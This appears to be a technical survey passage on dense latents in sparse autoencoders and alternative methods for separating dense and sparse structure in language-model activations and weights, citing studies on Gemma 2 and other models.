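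Meaningful-word latents appear in the earliest layers. Sun and colleagues compared the firing of dense latents with word classes in about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, a collection of grammatically labelled English texts. Single classes such as verbs predicted the firing poorly, but a combined class of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs scored about 0.8 for many latents. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which in this yes-or-no case is the average of the share of firing tokens that belong to the class and the share of non-firing tokens that do not. Guessing would score 0.5. The latents therefore follow this grammatical class only approximately, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether the model uses it.

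The later study only partly confirmed another finding by Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. Such alignment would be unsurprising, because an SAE gains most from reconstructing those directions. One antipodal pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, but other dense latents do not lie mainly in the first five components. The aligned pair had no obvious meaning. In layer 12, changing the L0 and the dictionary size neither removed such latents nor produced many more.

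*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports that dense latents are unusually similar in direction to the SAE's constant $b$. Sun and colleagues later found the same in a group of very frequent latents. A latent along $b$ changes how much of the constant the SAE adds on each token. This suggests that some dense latents adjust a component that nearly every activation vector contains, though it does not show what that component represents.

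Together, the six classes account for less than half of the dense latents. A few latents passed the tests for two classes, and Sun and colleagues assigned each to the class whose test they trusted more. They interpreted latents at only one dictionary size and one L0 per layer, almost entirely on Gemma 2 2B. The classes are therefore better established as examples of what dense latents can carry than as a list that would hold for other models.

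### Changes from layer to layer

The information that dense latents carry changes with depth in the model. In early layers, they track word classes and positions within sentences and paragraphs. In the middle layers they respond to larger units of meaning, and in the last layers they affect the output. Latents for position within the whole text appear throughout the model, as does the pair that reconstructs most of the first principal component.

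Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces that dense latents span at different layers, using latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. They measured principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines to larger subspaces. The median angle is near 0° when two subspaces largely overlap and near 90° when they barely overlap. The subspaces were similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, but those of the last few layers differed strongly from those of the early layers. The subspaces of 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents per layer had median angles near 90° for every pair of layers.

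Because each layer adds to the same residual stream, a dense component can persist until a later layer cancels it. The stable subspace from layer 10 to layer 22 may therefore carry one set of variables that stays available throughout those layers. Overlapping subspaces alone do not prove this, since the model could use the same directions for different variables at different layers.

### Stable subspaces, unstable latents

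*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that retraining an SAE from another random seed changes its individual dense latents but leaves the subspace they span nearly the same.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a network stores two independent dense variables, $v_1$ and $v_2$, along orthogonal directions $u_1$ and $u_2$. The same activation vector also has a description along the two diagonals:

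$$v_1 u_1 + v_2 u_2 = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{v_1 - v_2}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

An SAE can have an antipodal pair of latents for each of the network's directions or for each diagonal. Both options give exact reconstruction with two latents active on nearly every token, so TopK does little to favour either. An L1 penalty can even favour the diagonals, which are the wrong description. If both variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the coefficients add up to 1 on average along the network's directions and to 0.94 along the diagonals.

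The choice of directions matters much more for sparse features. When only $v_1$ is active, describing the activation takes one coefficient with the network's directions and two with the diagonals. Sparsity therefore helps an SAE find the right directions when the features are sparse, but helps little when they are dense.

For this reason, Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the network's features. For example, their position latents that correlate with the distance from the last full stop also tend to correlate with the distance from the last newline, and a single latent may combine the two. The cut-off of 0.4 would not exclude even a latent that mixes several variables, since an equal combination of five independent, normally distributed variables still has a rank correlation of about 0.43 with each.

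A label for a single dense latent is therefore much less reliable than a claim about the subspace. Another training run could replace a latent labelled "distance from the start of the sentence" with two latents that each mix part of this variable with part of another. But an experiment on a direction is valid whether or not that direction is one of the network's own units. For example, removing the information along latent 14325 lowers the entropy of the model's predictions in either case.

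Sparse latents can be unstable too. EleutherAI, an AI research group, used different random seeds to train two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the same part of the language model Pythia 160M. Only 53% of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found a similar pattern in a larger comparison across models, layers and types of SAE. The latents that did not recur were concentrated in subspaces that did recur. In an artificial data set with known features in a low-dimensional subspace, SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. Most of the unstable latents are rarely active, and they contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, so the study does not directly replicate the result for dense latents. But it suggests that the ambiguity can arise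 wherever several features share a small subspace.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a paper on how representations compare across networks, describes this freedom as an approximate symmetry within groups of latents that are active together. It also warns that a description inferred for an unstable latent in one training run may not transfer to another. To compare dense latents between SAEs, researchers should therefore compare the subspaces first.

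### Dense features in a cross-layer transcoder

In April 2025, Brian Chen and Josh Batson looked at dense features in transcoders, another kind of dictionary, in a short note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. An SAE reconstructs the activation vector it receives, whereas a transcoder uses that vector to predict the output of part of the network, in this case an MLP, the block of neurons in each transformer layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

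The transcoder, from Anthropic's work on its Haiku model, had 30 million features. The researchers had often assumed that features active on a large share of tokens were noise, but when they inspected the ten densest, they found plausible interpretations for six. Many of these interpretations involve grammar or how text is split into tokens. The interpreted features include ones for content words, newlines and commas, one for tokens that are unlikely to end a sentence, and one for tokens that could end a sentence or clause.

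This adds to the evidence from SAEs because it concerns what the network computes. A transcoder uses a dense feature to predict MLP outputs on many tokens. But only the content-word feature resembles a dense latent in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. The note is also preliminary and rests on the researchers' own reading of examples, without a test like those for the six classes.

Chen and Batson were surprised to find features this dense in so large a dictionary, since they expected feature splitting to break them up. Because these features survived, Chen and Batson suspected that all ten have an interpretable role. This inference is not very strong because, at least in an SAE, there is no reason for a variable along a single line to split into more than two latents, whether or not the network uses it.

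Chen and Batson compared the directions that the dense transcoder features write to across all layers and found no antipodal pairs. The two features closest to opposite in meaning, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible ends of sentences or clauses, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. The features for content words, newlines and commas pointed in fairly similar directions, with similarities of about 0.5.

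The difference in purpose may explain why the transcoder lacks antipodal pairs. An SAE needs two latents to reconstruct a variable that extends in both directions from the constant. A transcoder only has to represent what the MLPs do with the variable. If they respond only when the variable is high, one feature is enough, and if they respond to high and low values in unrelated ways, the two features need not write in opposite directions. Antipodal pairs therefore come from how SAEs describe dense variables, and their absence in a transcoder is not evidence against the variables being real.

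### Does the network depend on the dense subspace?

Sun and colleagues intervened on particular directions, not on the whole dense subspace. Deng, Jin and colleagues came closer to testing all of it in a 2026 paper, *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B together with a 24-dimensional linear component that could absorb dense structure before the SAE did. The number of dense latents fell by up to 84%, so the linear component contained much of what the dense latents had represented.

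Removing the component from the model's activations multiplied the cross-entropy, a measure of error in predicting the next token, by 7.5. Removing the 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with it multiplied the cross-entropy by only 2.9. The model therefore depends heavily on this component.

The size of the effect exaggerates how much information the component carries. Guessing uniformly among Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens gives a cross-entropy of about 12.5. If the model's normal cross-entropy were 2.5, a 7.5-fold increase would raise it to 18.8, far worse than uniform guessing. A model that merely lacked information would not do so badly. Removing the component probably also leaves vectors so unlike the normal ones that later layers make confident errors.

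Another comparison supports this conclusion. The component nearly coincides with the first 24 principal components, yet removing those multiplied the cross-entropy by only 2.8, far less than removing the component did. The exact damage therefore depends on small differences in the subspace removed.

Deng, Jin and colleagues also classified questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, by topic. Removing the component reduced the accuracy from 98.7% to chance, whereas removing 2,048 sparse latents related to topics barely changed it. This fits the context-binding latents that Sun and colleagues found in the same layer, which also follow what a text is about. Here, too, the information appears to belong to the subspace, and the result does not show which directions within it the network uses.

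## How can dense and sparse features be found together?

One common response to dense latents has been to train SAEs without them, because people and automated systems often fail to explain these latents. However, the model depends heavily on its dense subspace.

### Penalising frequent latents

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the JumpReLU loss for this purpose. Averaged over tokens, the ordinary sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the activation frequencies $\omega_i$, so one latent that fires on 30% of tokens costs as much as ten that fire on 3% each. The new penalty adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Up to a choice of constants, it is

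$$\lambda \sum_i \left(\omega_i + \frac{\omega_i^2}{\omega_0}\right)$$

The frequencies are estimates from each training batch, and $\omega_0$ is the frequency at which the two terms are equal. With $\omega_0$ at 10%, the penalty is 4% larger than before for a latent that fires on 0.4% of tokens, and four times as large for one that fires on 30%.

A penalty on the squared frequencies alone would have been simpler, but for a given mean frequency it would minimise their variance. The frequencies would then cluster around the mean, leaving few rare latents as well as few dense ones.

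The test used SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed nearly all the very frequent latents and changed the rest of the frequency distribution little. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU loss but still compared well with that of TopK and Gated SAEs.

The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the scores. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. A plain average of these prediction scores showed no clear pattern. When Smith and colleagues weighted each latent by its frequency, nearly all the SAEs scored lower as L0 rose, but those with the new penalty improved once L0 was high enough. The team has no good explanation for this. At low L0, Gated SAEs had the best weighted scores.

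A reader of the post objected that the frequent latents might be basis directions of a dense subspace, or parts of a common multidimensional feature. Such latents would fire often and look meaningless at first glance. Splitting them into rarer latents would then make the SAE represent the network's features less accurately, even if the interpretability scores improved. The reader also saw no principled reason why the spread of the frequencies should matter, whereas the ordinary penalty at least corresponds to a short description of the activations.

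The team had raised a similar doubt in its own conclusions. It suggested that some frequent latents might be legitimate and others pathological, and that the penalty might merely split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as obscure. In reply to the reader, team members called the penalty a proof of concept and defended ad hoc training methods, as long as the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The reader agreed but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this.

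Splitting is a danger with this formula. With $\omega_0$ at 10%, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens contributes 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 to the sum. Ten latents that fire on 3% each together contribute only 0.39, so the loss rewards the split whether or not the network distinguishes the ten cases.

A dense variable that lies along a single line is also hard to split into sparse latents. A latent that reads along the line fires whenever the readout is above its threshold. To fire rarely, it needs either a very high threshold, which leaves most values unencoded, or an encoder direction that mixes in another feature. For example, if the variable is position in the text, one latent might respond to nouns late in the text and another to commas late in the text. The sparsity penalty can therefore turn a dense variable into composed latents, each of which combines the variable with another feature.

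The evidence on whether to remove dense latents is mixed. The subspace-removal experiment of Sun and colleagues favours keeping them, since it traced their density to the activations rather than to the SAE's training. An informal pruning test gives some support for removing them. A researcher deleted the 2,041 latents that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens from an SAE with 8,192 latents, which lowered its L0 to just under 40. The pruned SAE had a higher reconstruction error than a larger SAE with the same L0, but it preserved slightly more of the language model's performance. Some of what frequent latents reconstruct may therefore matter little for the output. However, the test covered only one layer, and the 3.8% cut-off also removed many latents that do not count as dense.

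In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues used the frequency penalty to supplement a main penalty that depends on the squared difference between L0 and a target value. Since the target largely fixes the total activity, the frequency penalty mostly moves activity from one latent to another. If no latent fires on more than 10% of tokens, a variable with a value on every token needs at least ten latents to cover all tokens, whereas an antipodal pair would otherwise be enough. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes JumpReLU SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models trained with the ordinary L0 penalty. Comparing dense latents between the two collections would partly measure this difference in training.

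For transcoders, McDougall and colleagues also tried a way of accommodating dense structure instead of suppressing it. They added a matrix that maps the input of the MLP directly to the predicted output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\, x$$

The matrix acts on every token and computes any linear part of the MLP's output, so the transcoder needs no latents for that part. Adding the matrix lowered the transcoders' error at the same L0.

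### A dense part plus a sparse part

Signal processing has a general model for such a division. Tasissa and colleagues write an observed vector as

$$y = Ax + Bu$$

For a language model, $y$ would be the activation vector. The columns of $A$ are directions, and $x$ now stands for their coefficients, which may all be non-zero. The columns of $B$ form an ordinary dictionary, and $u$ is its sparse list of coefficients.

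If $A$ and $B$ are known, the remaining question is whether $y$ determines the two parts. Tasissa and colleagues prove that it does if

$$s < \frac{1}{\mu\sqrt{r}}$$

Here $s$ is the number of non-zero entries of $u$, and $r$ is the dimension of the subspace spanned by the columns of $A$. As before, $\mu$ is a coherence, here between an orthonormal basis of that subspace and an orthonormal basis of the subspace spanned by the $s$ active columns of $B$. The theorem also requires the active columns to be linearly independent, and it excludes any part of $x$ that $A$ maps to zero.

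The proof compares two decompositions of the same vector. If they use the same active columns, subtracting one from the other gives a vector that lies in both subspaces. The cosine similarity between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other is at most $s\sqrt{r}\,\mu$. If this bound is below 1, the subspaces share only the zero vector, so the decompositions are identical.

For a small case, take four dimensions, let $A$ have the single column $(1,1,1,1)/2$, and let the columns of $B$ be the four axes. Then $r = 1$, $\mu = 1/2$, and the condition is $s < 2$. The vector $(3,3,3,8)$ has one active axis:

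$$(3,3,3,8) = 3\,(1,1,1,1) + 5\,(0,0,0,1)$$

No other multiple of $(1,1,1,1)$ leaves a remainder along just one axis. With two active axes, there can be two answers:

$$(3,3,8,8) = 3\,(1,1,1,1) + 5\,(0,0,1,1) = 8\,(1,1,1,1) - 5\,(1,1,0,0)$$

This is the zero-point problem again, since either the last two entries are unusually high or the first two are unusually low. The theorem assumes we know in advance which axes are active. If we knew they were the last two, only the first answer would be possible. A corollary drops this assumption, but it requires the dense subspace to share no direction with the span of the pooled active columns of any two candidate answers, which can include up to $2s$ columns. In the example, the dense direction combines all four axes, while two answers with one active axis each involve at most two. A single active axis is therefore identifiable even if we don't know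 which one it is.

The condition is very strict for a language model. For a 24-dimensional dense subspace in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, with $\mu = 1/48$ (the smallest coherence that two complete orthonormal bases can have), it allows at most nine active sparse features. A different estimate in the same proof gives a looser limit. The largest cosine similarity is also at most $\mu\sqrt{rs}$, so $s < 1/(r\mu^2)$ is enough, which allows 95 active sparse features. If the dense subspace is orthogonal to the sparse features' directions, $\mu$ is zero and the condition sets no limit. Toy models suggest that training moves frequent features towards this arrangement.

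When $A$ is known, the two parts are fairly easy to find. Projecting out the dense subspace leaves a sparse-coding problem with slightly altered directions. In the example, this subtracts the average of the four entries, which turns $(3,3,3,8)$ into $(-1.25, -1.25, -1.25, 3.75)$, or five times the altered fourth axis. Tasissa and colleagues instead recover both parts together by minimising $\lVert Ax \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert_1$ among all pairs $(x, u)$ that reproduce $y$. In simulations, recovery became less reliable when they raised the number of dense columns from a tenth to half of the dimension of $y$.

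They also learned $A$ and $B$ from images, using an autoencoder with a dense code and a sparse code. The dense part captured smooth areas and the sparse part captured edges. A few dense columns worked best for removing noise. At one noise level, the score was 24.81 when 4 of the 64 columns were dense and 23.68 when 32 were.

An ordinary sparse network with a learned bias for each column also scored 24.81 at that noise level, and its columns fell into three groups. A few had small biases and fired densely, most had larger biases and fired sparsely, and the rest never fired. This resembles the frequency distribution of SAEs on language models and suggests that an SAE can form a dense part without being designed to have one.

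The theorem requires a known $A$, but nobody knows $A$ for language models. If $A$ is not fixed in advance, researchers must choose its dimension, and a large enough $A$ could represent every activation vector with no sparse part. For images, smoothness is an independent reason to assign something to the dense part, but nobody knows of an equivalent property of activations. Even if the subspace is identified correctly, we still don't know which directions within it the network uses, and dense latents have the same problem. The 24-dimensional component of Deng, Jin and colleagues is a dense part with a learned $A$. The researchers had to choose its dimension, and its directions need not match the variables the network uses.

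### A part that earlier tokens predict

The order of the tokens offers another way to define the dense part. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, start from the observation that the SAE loss is a sum over tokens, with no term that connects one token to another. In Bayesian terms, minimising such a loss is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under a prior that treats the tokens as independent:

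$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the list of coefficients for token $t$ and $R$ is the sparsity penalty. The prior has the same form at every position, which implies that the number of active features does not tend to change as a text goes on.

Lubana and colleagues tested these assumptions on the activations of two language models. At each token position, they estimated the intrinsic dimension across many texts, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the activations vary. It rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant in artificial comparison data whose statistics did not change over time. This fits the idea that a model accumulates information as it processes a text. An SAE with a fixed L0, however, uses the same number of active features for the five-hundredth token as for the fifth.

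The activations were also far from independent. Projecting a token's activation vector onto the span of the 500 preceding tokens' vectors explained up to 80% of its variance. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, since the span of 500 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions captures on average 22% of the squared length of an unrelated random vector. Activations that share a large common component would overlap more, even if they came from unrelated texts. The 80% is therefore an upper estimate of what the context contributes.

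Another theorem applies when the activations lie on a smooth surface that has $m$ dimensions around some point. If an SAE has a low error and an L0 budget of $K \leq m$ active latents, some neighbouring points must activate different sets of latents. For example, suppose ten variables can all change slightly but only five latents may be active. A fixed set of five latents can follow changes in at most five dimensions, so the SAE has to switch latents to follow the rest. The theorem of Dalili and Mahdavi is about how many latents a tight budget requires, while this one implies that two nearly identical activation vectors can have quite different codes.

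Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, divides each activation vector into a predictable part and a novel part, which share a dictionary $D$:

$$x_t = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

An attention mechanism computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ by comparing the current token with earlier ones and taking a weighted average of their codes. A TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes the novel code $z_{n,t}$ from what is left. The sparsity constraint applies only to the novel code, so the predictable code can be as dense as necessary. The predictable part is what a mixture of earlier codes can express. It is not a forecast made before the token arrives, because the current activation vector helps to choose the weights.

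They trained the method and several SAEs on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B. It explained 73% of the variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, practically the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The two parts contributed very differently:

| | Predictable part | Novel part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reconstruction's length | 74–80% | 20–26% |
| Share of the variance explained | 11–17% | 64–66% |

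A component that is the same for every token adds to a vector's length but not to the variance. The figures therefore suggest that much of the predictable part changes little from token to token, and that some of it plays the same role as the constant $b$ in an ordinary SAE. Although the predictable part is large, the novel part accounts for most of the differences between tokens.

The predictable and novel codes separate slow changes from fast ones. Lubana and colleagues split each text's activations into a slow half and a fast half, then measured how similarly each code and each half arrange the tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half. The novel code's scores were nearly the reverse. The SAEs scored about 0.35 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half, so they represent slow information less well.

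In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event. SAE codes showed little of this effect and tended to group tokens by word, for example putting occurrences of "and" together. Adding noise to the activations also damaged the SAEs' reconstructions more quickly.

Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb although "the old man" looks like a phrase. Clustering the predictable codes gave the correct structure, while clustering SAE codes gave the misleading one. Across 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat", only the predictable codes consistently related the subject, verb and object. The predictable codes also reflected relations that a model can learn only from the current text, and they followed the turns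 of a dialogue smoothly.

Part of this smoothness comes from the method's design. The predictable codes of neighbouring tokens are averages of nearly the same earlier codes, so they would be similar even if the network represented no events. Agreement with event boundaries is better evidence that the network represents events, because the averaging does not determine where the codes change. Lubana and colleagues also acknowledge that their method still assumes independence, now for the novel part, which may not hold either.

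A more important limit for finding dense features is that slow and dense are different properties. A variable for the topic of a text is slow and may also be dense. A variable for word class has a value on every token but changes from one token to the next, so most of it should fall into the novel part, where the sparsity constraint applies. The same should be true of the dense latents for the first letter of the next token. A feature for one rare topic is sparse over the whole data set but predictable within a text about that topic. The method therefore suits some classes of dense latents that Sun and colleagues describe, such as the context-binding latents, better than others.

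### Features in what the weights read and write

These methods all describe an activation vector as a sum, so they cannot give both families in the animal example their proper coefficients. Parameter decomposition avoids the problem because it splits the network's weights instead of its activations. In the notation of *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), it approximates the output of a weight matrix $W$ for token $t$ by

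$$W x_t \approx \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c \cdot x_t)\,u_c$$

Each component $c$ reads along the direction $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The number $g_{t,c}$ is the component's causal importance at token $t$, which is zero if the computation at that token does not need the component. Training optimizes for components that add up to the original weights, with few of them important for any one token.

The readouts $v_c \cdot x_t$ do not have to rebuild $x_t$. In an earlier example, three circuits read the values 3, 4 and 5 from the vector $(3, 4)$. A matrix that does this has one row per circuit:

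$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is the sum of three components, each of which reads along one row and writes to one output. All three readouts have the values that the circuits use. Nothing is counted twice, because the components add up to the matrix and not to the activation vector. The singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into such parts, would give only two components here. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that their method can find more components than the rank of the matrix and that it chooses them by their effects on later computation.

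Parameter decomposition also differs from an SAE in when its sparsity penalty applies to a dense variable: only on tokens where the output depends on a component that reads the variable, rather than on every token where the variable has a value.

The method now needs far fewer computing resources than its first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced in January 2025. Every component in that version was as long as the network's whole list of parameters, so a thousand components took a thousand times the memory of the network. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call the first version impractical because of the computation it requires and its sensitivity to training settings. Their replacement splits individual matrices into components that each have one reading direction and one writing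 direction. For a matrix with 2,304 rows and 2,304 columns, each component takes 4,608 numbers, while the whole matrix takes 5.3 million.

The largest model decomposed in detail by 2026 is the four-layer one with 67 million parameters. The decomposition includes the attention layers, which SAEs and transcoders have struggled to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues used the components as nodes in graphs of the model's computation on particular prompts, and they consider the approach more or less ready for larger models. Researchers have also applied an extension of the stochastic version to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and located some interpretable components.

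The amount of computation required is still an obstacle. To reduce it, Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* looks only for the components that process chosen inputs. A single catch-all component, which can read and write along many directions, handles all other data. They tested this on toy models and small transformers, including a four-block transformer from which they extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language for styling web pages. The catch-all makes the search practical, but whatever it handles remains unexplained.

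None of these results shows a sparse and a dense family sharing a subspace in a trained language model. Parameter decomposition can also fail to single out one set of directions in a dense subspace. Suppose a matrix reads six variables, all six matter on every token, and its outputs are always used together. We can then replace the six reading directions with six mixtures of them and adjust the writing directions to keep the matrix the same. Both versions have six important components, so counting components does not favour the original directions. The rotation of the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku might be such a case, since it acts on the whole curve at once. Parameter decomposition has an advantage only if different computations need different variables on different tokens, as the circuits for elephants and for size do.

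### What each method assumes about the dense part

The methods differ mainly in what they take the dense part to be:

| Method | Assumption about the dense part | What it returns for the dense part |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Frequent latents are mostly undesirable | Rarer latents or reconstruction error |
| Signed codes | A dense variable is a line with two ends | One signed latent instead of an antipodal pair |
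| Subspace-Aware SAE | Dense variables form groups of limited size | A subspace for each group |
| Dense plus sparse coding | It fills one subspace of a chosen dimension | That subspace and a vector in it |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Codes of earlier tokens can express it | A slowly changing vector |
| Parameter decomposition | Separate parts of the weights read it | A reading and a writing direction for each part |

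Only parameter decomposition takes its evidence from the network's computation. The other methods rely on activation statistics, so at best they can find a subspace, and interventions are then needed to identify the variables in it. But these methods are much easier to apply to large models. *Gemma Scope 2*, for example, covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the four-layer model.

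The methods' assumptions also conflict. If a dense variable records word class, the frequency penalty favours splitting it into several rarer latents, dense plus sparse coding would put it in $Ax$, and Temporal Feature Analysis would put most of it in the sparse part. If two of these methods give different results about whether a language model has a dense feature, the cause may be their definitions rather than the model.

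Researchers who already know which variable they want can avoid such assumptions by training a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples and works the same way for sparse and dense features. Smith and colleagues compared probes with SAEs for detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways the training examples did not cover. Probes on the activations were nearly perfect. A single SAE latent could not fit the training examples, while about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the probes on the new kinds of request.

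Probes on the SAE's reconstruction were also worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. But Smith and colleagues note that the probe's direction may mix many concepts, so the probe's accuracy does not establish that the network has a single feature for harmful intent.
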